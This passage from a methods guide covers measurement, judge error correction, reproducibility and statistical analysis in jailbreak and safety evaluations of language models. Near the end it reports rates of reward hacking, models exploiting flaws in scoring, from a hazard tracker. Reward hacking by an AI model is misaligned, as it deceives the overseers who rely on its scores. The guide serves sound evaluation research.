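Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The first is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a company to label 4,272. The paper also counts 1,437 responses as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of the total and the paper says that low harm ratings were the most common. It calls this split "relatively balanced", which neither version supports. The judges' average accuracy across all behaviours is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

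If the counts are right, people rejected about 78% of the responses that the StrongREJECT classifier had flagged. The same classifier had the highest rank correlation with people in its developers' own test. The two studies used different attacks, models and labelling rules, so neither result refutes the other, but a judge's good record in one study is weak evidence that it will work in the next.

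### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the share of responses that meet the success criterion. The true positive rate (TPR), another name for recall, is the probability that the judge passes a real success. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it passes a failure. The judge's successes are the real ones it recognises plus the failures it wrongly passes, so on average it reports

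$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports enough detail to check the first formula. People labelled 240 of 375 responses unsafe, or 64.0%. The judge missed 19 of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 12 of the 135 safe ones, so its TPR was 92.1% and its FPR 8.9%. The formula gives 0.921 × 0.64 + 0.089 × 0.36, or 62.1%, which matches the 233 responses that the judge flagged. The judge was wrong on 8.3% of responses, but its unsafe rate was less than two points below the human rate because the 12 false flags offset 12 of the 19 misses.

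Errors are more harmful when they differ between the two systems in a comparison. In the invented example, the judge reported an ASR of 30% without the defence and 20% with it, on 200 base prompts. Suppose it recognises 90% of real successes from both versions. It wrongly passes 10% of the undefended model's failures, because that model often gives long, evasive replies. The defended model's refusals are short and clear, so the judge wrongly passes only 2% of its failures. The true rates are then

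$$\alpha_{\text{undefended}} = \frac{0.30-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 25\%, \qquad \alpha_{\text{defended}} = \frac{0.20-0.02}{0.90-0.02} \approx 20.5\%$$

| | Undefended | Defended (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes the judge reported | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, real successes | 45 | 37 |
| Of these, failures wrongly passed | 15 | 3 |
| Real successes the judge missed | 5 | 4 |
| All real successes | 50 | 41 |

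The defence stopped about nine attacks, not 20, so the gain falls from ten points to under five. Most of the apparent improvement came from a change in the style of refusal.

If the researchers had instead applied the undefended model's 10% to both versions, they would have calculated a defended rate of 12.5% and concluded that the true gain was 12.5 points, even more than they first reported. An error rate averaged over all systems can therefore make a comparison worse, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each attack and target model. A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make their rates look different. In their illustration, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

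Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real ones the judge missed, so it estimates TPR·α instead of α. For the undefended model it would give 22.5% instead of 25%. The error is small when the judge finds nearly all the real successes. But for Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, the correction would turn a reported 8% into just under 8%, when the true rate was about 45%.

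The full formula becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the script then divides by a small number. With Qwen2.5-7B, an error of one point in the reported rate would become an error of about six points in the corrected rate. A negative corrected rate suggests that the error rates came from a different kind of response. The formula also assumes one response per goal. If any of several attempts can succeed, researchers must measure the errors for each goal after the whole selection procedure. The labelled sample also limits how certain the corrected rate can be, and the statistical analysis has to account for this.

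### When the judge also guides the attack

Some attacks use a judge's scores to search for a prompt. The search keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. If the same judge then grades the final responses, it will repeat many of those mistakes.

Suppose an attack makes 50 attempts on each of 200 goals and never succeeds. As in the earlier calculation by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures would record a success on about 39.5% of the goals, or 79. A second judge with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would pass about one of those 79 responses.

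Different judges' mistakes are correlated. Schwinn and colleagues found that each judge was much less accurate than usual on responses that all the other judges got wrong. The final judge should therefore differ substantially from the guiding judge, and people should read a sample of the successes.

Using separate models to pick and judge responses may not always change the results much. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge from the Generation Exploitation study to pick the responses as well, replacing the separate scoring model, the attack success rate (ASR) rose only modestly. But the Generation Exploitation team had trained both models in the same way, so the models may have had similar weaknesses.

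Nguyen and colleagues disclose that their rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under that judge. They did not test whether this overlap helped the attack. A package should at least list any model that has two roles, so that readers can grade the saved responses with another judge.

### The human-labelled sample

To measure a judge's errors, people have to label some responses that it passed and some that it rejected. Rejected responses are far more common in most studies, so researchers often sample the two groups at different rates and then need to weight the results.

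In the invented example, the judge passed 60 of the undefended model's responses and rejected 140. Suppose the researchers label 20 of the passed responses and find 15 real successes and five failures. Each labeled response represents three passed responses, so it gets a weight of three. They also label 28 of the rejected responses, each with a weight of five, and find one real success. The weighted totals are 45 successes correctly passed, five successes wrongly rejected, 15 failures wrongly passed and 135 failures correctly rejected. These give the TPR of 90% and FPR of 10% used above. Without the weights, the estimates would be 94% and 16%.

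The package should include the counts behind the error rates, because papers calculate those rates differently. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These match 10 and 26 errors divided by all 270 labelled responses. The usual method divides false positives by the safe responses and false negatives by the unsafe ones, which, judging from the paper's other figures, would make both rates about 13%. A reader who put the published rates into the correction formula would get the wrong answer.

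Researchers should also save the judge's verdict on every response. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) sampled 300 responses for human labelling, but compared the human labels with the main judge's verdicts on only 97, because the individual verdicts on the rest had not been saved. Agreement on those 97 was high, with a kappa of 0.90. But in one control condition, the judge had put the attack success rate at 32.3% where human readers found far fewer successes, and the overall agreement figure would not have revealed this.

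For the grading step, the invented study should release:

- the complete script, including the rules for shortening, selection, ties and missing verdicts
- the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and the weights if they are public
- the judge's raw reply, parsed score and final verdict for every response
- the written success criterion and the instructions to the human labellers
- the labelled sample, with each person's label, how the researchers resolved disagreements, and the chance each response had of entering the sample
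- the agreement between labellers, and between labellers and judge
- counts of both kinds of error for each combination of attack and target model
- a statement of whether the labellers knew which model or attack had produced a response
- any part that the judge played in the attack

### Closed and retired judges

Souly and colleagues warned in 2024 that results from a hosted judge may not be reproducible if the provider changes the model. They therefore released their judge, StrongREJECT, in two forms: instructions for any language model, and a small open classifier trained on about 15,000 responses that the first version had graded. But using the same instructions with a new model creates a new judge. Nguyen and colleagues point out that StrongREJECT's original accuracy tests do not establish the accuracy of their version, which runs on Qwen3-30B.

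A hosted judge can be hard to use even while it is available. Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study partly because sending harmful text for grading often got accounts suspended. An outsider who tries to re-score a study may have the same problem.

An open judge avoids these difficulties, but it isn't always better. The small open model in Bin Safi's study gave the same verdicts every time but found no compliant responses. If a closed judge agrees more closely with people, researchers can use it for the main result and also grade every response with an open one. Readers can then re-run the open judge and see how far the conclusion depends on the closed one.

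The human-labelled sample becomes more valuable once a judge is retired. A later team can run a new judge on the same responses, measure its errors for each system, and correct the new rates. If the corrected rates are near 25% and 20.5%, the claim about the defence no longer depends on a model that nobody can run. If they aren't, the team can check the labelled responses on which the two judges disagreed to see which judge matched the human labels.

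## Saved outputs, run settings and computing environment

For a claim about a hosted model, the saved responses are often the most useful file in the package. Once the provider changes or retires the model, nobody can re-run the experiment or test a re-implemented attack on the same target, but anyone with the responses can still re-score them. Saved verdicts are a poor substitute because nobody can recover a response from a label such as "success".

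Saved responses can't show how the model would have handled a stronger attack. Testing that requires the model itself, and providers often update or withdraw proprietary models without notice. This is the other reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models. The choice makes the study easier to repeat, but somebody still has to test the hosted models that people use.

### One record per attempt

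The protocol for the invented defence calls for 8,000 responses, and each should have its own record. This record describes the fourth attempt on one base prompt.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | fraud-017, defended version, with attack, attempt 4 of 10 |
| Prompt | Full text as the model received it, and its hash |
| System prompt | None |
| Response | Full text, 412 tokens |
| Why the response ended | The model finished |
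| Token limit | 1,024 |
| Model | Open model with 8 billion parameters, release of 12 March 2026, checksum of the weights |
| Defence | Commit a41f9c, threshold 0.5 |
| Provider and hardware | The researchers' own server, one H100 GPU, 16-bit weights |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 (choose only among the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability) |
| Seed | 1704 |
| Errors and retries | One timeout before the model received the prompt, then one retry |
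| Date and time | 14 May 2026, 10:32 UTC |
| Verdict | Rubric score 0.625, success, with the judge's name and version |

The hash is a checksum of the prompt. If the prompt is too dangerous to publish, the researchers can release only the hash, and anyone who later gets access to the prompt can confirm that it is the right text. But a hash doesn't hide a prompt taken from a public collection, because a reader can hash every prompt in the collection and look for a match.

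The token limit and the reason for stopping show whether the response was cut off before any harmful detail. Under the protocol, a crash or an empty reply uses up an attempt, but the researchers resent this prompt because the model never received it. Without the error log, a reader couldn't tell whether they resent it for that reason or kept retrying until the defended model gave a convenient answer.

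### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

The same prompt can get different replies even when the seed is reused or the temperature is set to zero. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so reusing it should reproduce the same random choices. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should leave no random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not numerical differences in the calculation that comes before it.

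Those differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010$$

A language model does many such additions for every token, and a tiny change in the result can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies diverge from that word on because each continues from different text.

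*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that results vary mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A common explanation is instead that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating a model's calculations on the same batch normally gives identical results. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the software changes the order of its additions to suit the size. The user can't see any of this, so the variation looks random.

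To measure it, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

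Hardware and numerical precision also affect the result. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning. In the common 16-bit format BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. This implies a gap of at least 17 points between the best and worst set-ups. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The accuracy of two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than two points on the same problems in BF16.

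In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same software on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the temperature set to zero. Depending on the model and the test, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems.

### How often a safety verdict changes

Outputs with different wording can receive the same verdict, since a reworded refusal is still a refusal. Two single-author studies measured how often safety labels change and got very different results.

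Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with five seeds each and had each response labelled "refuse", "partial" or "comply". At a temperature of zero, 4.9% to 12.0% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. At a temperature of one, 12.6% to 23.6% did. Unstable labels were concentrated among borderline requests. In one model, examined across all temperatures, 89% of the copyright requests had unstable labels, but none of the self-harm requests did.

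The judge caused some of the instability. For one model, Larsen attributes at least nine of the 81 changes at temperature zero to the judge alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) includes automated judging among the workflows that rely on the false assumption that the same input always gives the same output.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared small models' answers under different batch conditions. Automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed. A human reviewer then examined 63 candidate changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as compliance. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. This correction relies on one person's judgment, and the reviewer needed the responses from both conditions to make it.

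A larger comparison of 15 models in the same paper found rates from 0% to 2.39%, with more changes towards refusal than away from it. Kadadekar also re-ran 55 cases whose scores had changed. The label changed again in 22 of them with standard software and in none with batch-invariant code, which is good evidence that batching caused those changes.

Larsen's rates are higher partly because Larsen counts any change among three labels over five runs, without a human check of each change. On the invented defence's 200 base prompts, a rate of 0.16% would change less than one verdict and 2.39% would change about five, but 12% would change 24, more than the 20 on which the claim rests. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the total would move by less than 24. The researchers should still measure this variation on their own model instead of using a rate from either paper.

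### What identical output costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Standard software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved one took 42. On a shared server, one user's need for deterministic output can also slow other users' requests. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that a server handling 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of them needed deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower code.

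Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates short stretches of it in a fixed way. If the tokens differ, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests need no correction, and the extra work grows with the share of requests that need identical output.

Neither method guarantees the same text on a different type of GPU. To make the text match across GPUs, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. When Cooper and colleagues tested it, at most 0.51% of problems in any test still gave different text across GPUs. Their own system, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of additions in most of the model's calculations. It reduced the figure to at most 0.08% (one problem) and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

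If the order of operations isn't fixed, more numerical precision makes mismatches rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that cutting numerical error tenfold cuts the number of changed tokens roughly tenfold, with no threshold below which the changes stop.

These tools help find bugs and audit a particular reply, though outsiders can't install them on a provider's servers. They also make a reply repeatable, but that reply may not be typical of the model. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several randomly sampled runs where computing power allows, and using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. Averaging is better for most safety claims, because an attacker can ask more than once.

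### Providers, defaults and scaffolds

Ordinary settings can change a score by more than rounding does. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, describes several causes. Its tests measure capability rather than safety, but safety tests use the same software and services.

A reproducibility package should include the prompt and temperature, because evaluation libraries have different defaults. Four popular libraries had default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 for the same science test, GPQA-Diamond, and each worded the instructions differently. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much.

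The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent, had a clearer effect. On a software repair test, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

Epoch AI found that the choice of provider affected scores most. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a chart of 15 providers shows GLM-4.6, another open model, scoring around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some and below 40% with others. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or shortened replies, or allowed fewer tokens than advertised. One never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so all three levels gave the same score. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so the score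 gaps partly reflect unreliable service.

An empty reply lowers a model's score on a science test but makes the model look safer on a jailbreak test. Suppose the invented defence did nothing and the true attack success rate (ASR) was 30% for both versions. If a faulty provider returned only errors for a random third of the base prompts sent to the defended version, that version's measured ASR would be about 20%. Readers could find the mistake in the error log, but not in a file of verdicts, where the errors would appear as failed attacks.

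### Hosted models that change during or after a study

When a published attack later fails on a hosted model, the failure alone doesn't show whether the provider fixed the weakness, blocked only that attack, or did nothing. If the provider did nothing, the original result may have been wrong. Saved responses with dates let a reader check this by regrading those originally counted as successes.

Drift can also distort a comparison within one study. If researchers test the undefended version in March and the defended one in June, an update in April may produce the whole improvement. They can guard against this by testing both versions over the same days in random order, and by repeating a fixed set of prompts at intervals to look for a shift in the refusal rate. Changed wording alone is weak evidence of an update, because an unchanged model produced 80 different replies to the request about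 Feynman.

### Log formats and shared stores

Researchers can use an existing file format for these records. Inspect, an open-source evaluation library, writes a log for each run. Epoch AI hosts a viewer for these logs beside its own benchmark results, so readers can see the model's outputs behind a score. AdversariaLLM's token-level logs are more useful for finding errors in attack code.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format and public store for results from leaderboards, papers and evaluation logs, meant to make results from different tools easier to combine. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, the generation settings they used and how they computed the score. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 gave informal comments.

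The format includes individual outputs only where they are available, so it can accept old results that would otherwise be lost. Without the outputs, readers can compare scores but cannot re-score the results. The invented study should therefore publish its complete logs and link them to a summary in the shared format.

### Software, storage and privacy

The package should pin its dependencies by listing the exact version of every library. A container also bundles the code with the libraries and system files it needs. Epoch AI publishes task definitions that it describes as "extremely close" to the code it ran, and plans to link each run to the exact saved state of that code. Linking to the exact state is better because a single changed default can alter every response.

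A container doesn't include the GPU, and the GPU comparison by Cooper and colleagues shows how much can vary even when the software is identical. Some programs also tune themselves to the machine. In one test, an automatic search for the fastest settings chose the same settings on all three GPU types for only three of nine calculations. The memory limit also matters for agents. Anthropic found that a brief spike in memory use can shut down a container in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

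The date a chat template inserts can affect a result. When runs of Llama 3.2 spanned two days, Cooper and colleagues measured differences between GPUs of up to 37.6% where there would otherwise have been none. They fixed the date for their reported experiments.

Code repositories can change or disappear after publication, so researchers should also deposit a copy in an archive such as Zenodo, which gives each version a permanent identifier. Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out the responses. At about 4,000 characters each, the 8,000 responses in the invented study take up 32 megabytes uncompressed. An attack with 10,000 attempts on each of 200 goals, against both versions, would produce about 16 gigabytes, roughly the size of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights stored in 16 bits.

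Privacy is a better reason for caution about publishing logs, which can contain passwords for online services, the names of human labellers, and personal details from real users' requests or the model's replies. Researchers should remove these before publication and mark each edit. They should also rerun the judge on the edited responses and report how many verdicts change, because readers who re-score the public files will be grading the edited text.

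## Statistical tests and analysis code

In the invented example, the attack succeeded on 60 of the 200 base prompts without the defence and on 40 with it. The researchers still have to work out how much of that drop could be due to chance, and the right calculation depends on the claim.

| Claim | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| One system has an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% | Wilson interval |
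| One system does better than another on the same prompts | Paired difference and McNemar's test |
| One system does better than another on different prompts | Unpaired difference |
| One system is the best of many | Paired comparisons, corrected for their number |
| A rate holds over repeated runs or related prompts | Clustered standard errors or a mixed model |
| No attack succeeded | One-sided upper bound |

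All of these methods assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the researchers adjust for the judge's errors, the interval also has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Few safety evaluations include such calculations. Beyer and colleagues found that jailbreak papers rarely report uncertainty. A 2024 study by Guan and colleagues was an exception, but its key results would have been inconclusive on the public datasets alone. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the nine documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

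### An interval for one rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. For $k$ successes on $n$ prompts, with $\hat p = k/n$, it gives

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

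The standard error of a mean score is the square root of that mean's estimated variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it beside every score, along with the number of questions.

The formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is also unreliable in less extreme cases. They simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fell short. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

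$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval is called exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. Software computes both from the beta distribution, writing $B(q; a, b)$ for the point below which a share $q$ of that distribution lies:

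$$\big[\,B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1),\;\; B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k)\,\big]$$

This method guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually gives a wider interval than necessary. The table compares the three methods.

| Successes | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 14.5% to 25.5% | 15.0% to 26.1% | 14.7% to 26.2% |
| 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

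The choice of interval hardly matters for the defended model's 40 successes, but it matters a lot in the second row, where the textbook interval includes impossible rates and its upper end is four points too low. Safety tests often produce counts like that because good defences push rates towards zero and researchers divide small test sets into even smaller harm categories. The Wilson interval is as easy to compute and does no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to use the textbook one for a single success rate.

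### Two systems on the same prompts

The Wilson intervals for the two versions overlap (24.1% to 36.7% and 15.0% to 26.1%), but the defence may still have made a clear difference. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for scoring models, recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. That rule is too strict here because it ignores that both versions faced the same prompts. Some prompts are easy to exploit with or without the defence, and a paired analysis removes that shared variation.

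It needs the verdicts cross-tabulated:

| | Attack succeeds with defence | Attack fails with defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without defence | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Attack fails without defence | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two versions differ on 48 prompts. Call the 34 that succeed only without the defence $b$ and the 14 that succeed only with it $c$. The paired difference and its standard error are

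$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.10, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{46}}{200} \approx 0.034$$

The 95% interval is therefore 10 ± 6.6 points, or about 3 to 17. Miller's more general version also works for graded scores. It subtracts one system's score from the other's on each prompt, then computes the standard error of those differences.

McNemar's test asks how surprising the split of 34 to 14 would be if the defence did nothing. Each of the 48 prompts would then be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

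$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{48}} \approx 2.9$$

The p-value, the probability that a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance, is about 0.4%. The exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.55% and is the better choice when few prompts change verdict. Treating the two sets of verdicts as unrelated would have given a $z$ of about 2.3 and a p-value of 2.1%.

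The published rates of 30% and 20% aren't enough to recover the paired result. Anywhere from 0 to 40 prompts could have succeeded against both versions, so McNemar's $z$ could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.5. This is the strongest statistical reason to release the verdict for each prompt.

A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that one system is better than another. Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then update on the data. For 60 and 40 successes, even without pairing, the probability that the defended model has the lower true rate is about 99%. Many readers mistakenly interpret one minus the p-value as this probability.

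### How many prompts a comparison needs

The example in the section on grading scripts reduced the two rates to 25% and about 20.5%, so the real gap may be only five points. Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size. To tell 25% from 20% with 80% power, using separate prompts for each version and the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.80}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

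prompts for each version. Pairing cuts this to about 750 shared prompts if the versions still differ on 24% of them. With only 200, the paired test would detect a five-point gap about 30% of the time. A non-significant result from such a small test would be poor evidence that the defence does nothing.

Rarer harms need far larger tests. Kaur calculated that the power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% was 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with 400 from HarmBench. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts for each model. These figures treat the two models' results as independent, so a paired test should need fewer prompts. Kaur also had to assume the harm rates, because developers publish few estimates. Tests of this size are still likely to have low power, because halving the rate of a rare harm removes only a few harmful responses.

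Miller's formula for planning paired tests separates the variation between questions from the randomness of a model's answers. In one example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Each further answer helps less, because extra answers can't reduce the variation between questions.

### Repeated runs and related prompts

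The invented protocol calls for 8,000 responses, but the sample size for the main comparison is 200 because the comparison combines the ten responses to each prompt into one verdict. If the researchers also report the one-shot rate, they should average the ten individual verdicts on each prompt and treat that average as a single observation. Treating all 2,000 verdicts for one version as independent would make the interval too narrow.

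Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated observations of one case as independent samples. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. The packets share one random seed and one network layout, so the student has observed a single case many times. Similarly, testing one copy of a model trained to resist attack measures only that copy. A claim about the training method requires testing several copies trained with different seeds.

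Counting the wrong unit can hide the quantity that readers want. In the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the harmful share of the 1,640 responses because Anthropic reported only the number of prompts.

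Prompts from the same family are related too, since an attack that beats one wording of a request will often beat the others. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when results within a group are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For groups of $m$ results, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Researchers can also estimate the effect directly from the data with a clustered standard error. Let $e_{ic}$ be the difference between result $i$ in group $c$ and the overall average. Then

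$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i e_{ic}\Big)^2}$$

The formula first adds up the deviations within each group, so the standard error grows when those deviations have the same sign. Miller applied this method to Anthropic models on two reading tests and a multilingual maths test. The clustered standard errors were 3.05, 1.10 and 1.88 times as large as the ordinary ones, respectively.

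Suppose the 200 base prompts came from 40 families of five. If the paired differences had a correlation of 0.5 within families, the interval for the defence's gain would be about −1.5 to 21.5 points instead of 3 to 17, and the researchers could no longer rule out that the defence had no effect. This is a second reason to record each prompt's family in the data file.

The bootstrap can also account for pairing and clustering. It usually draws 10,000 new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. The middle 95% of those results form the interval. For the invented study, the script should draw whole families and keep both verdicts on each prompt together. Krishnamachari favours the bootstrap for irregular data, while Miller considers it unnecessary except with complicated sampling schemes or statistics. The bootstrap is not safe for small samples.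 After 0 successes in 200, every resample also contains 0 successes, so the interval has no width.

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of completing the task. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reported these rates over 25 scenarios:

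| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's launch announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the models with the lowest rates and does not mention GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two accounts may reflect different versions of the results. Neither gives the number of runs or an uncertainty interval. According to the announcement, the underlying results are public, but an outsider could calculate the uncertainty only if they include the result of each run.

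With one yes-or-no verdict on each of 25 scenarios, a rate could change only in steps of four points, so 0.8% implies repeated runs or partial scores. Ten equally weighted runs of each scenario wouldn't fit the reported percentages either, because the rate would jump from 4.0% for 10 hacks in 250 runs to 4.4% for 11.

Ten runs are still a convenient illustration. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the 250 runs would carry about as much information as 45 independent observations:

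$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{250}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 45$$

A rate near 4% would then have a standard error of about three points, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could easily be chance, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% could not. A model that hacked every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so the order of the leading models could depend on whether the test included that scenario.

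A hundred runs of each scenario would raise the effective sample size only from 45 to 49.5, and no number of runs could raise it above 50. To exceed that limit, Gray Swan would need more scenarios. The title of a November 2026 paper on planning evaluations, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, is good advice here.

### These prompts or prompts like them

The ceiling of 50 applies to claims about new scenarios of the same kind. If the claim is only about how often a model hacks on these 25 scenarios, every additional run makes the estimate more precise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report as NIST AI 800-3.

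The distinction can change a conclusion. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which treats the questions as a random sample, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. In the invented study, if the defended model always gave the same replies, its ASR on the 200 prompts would be exactly 20%. The interval of 15% to 26% applies to the wider collection from which the researchers drew those prompts.

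Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. For the one-shot rate in the invented study, a simple version would be

$$\log\frac{P(y_{it}=1)}{1-P(y_{it}=1)} = \mu + \beta\,D + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

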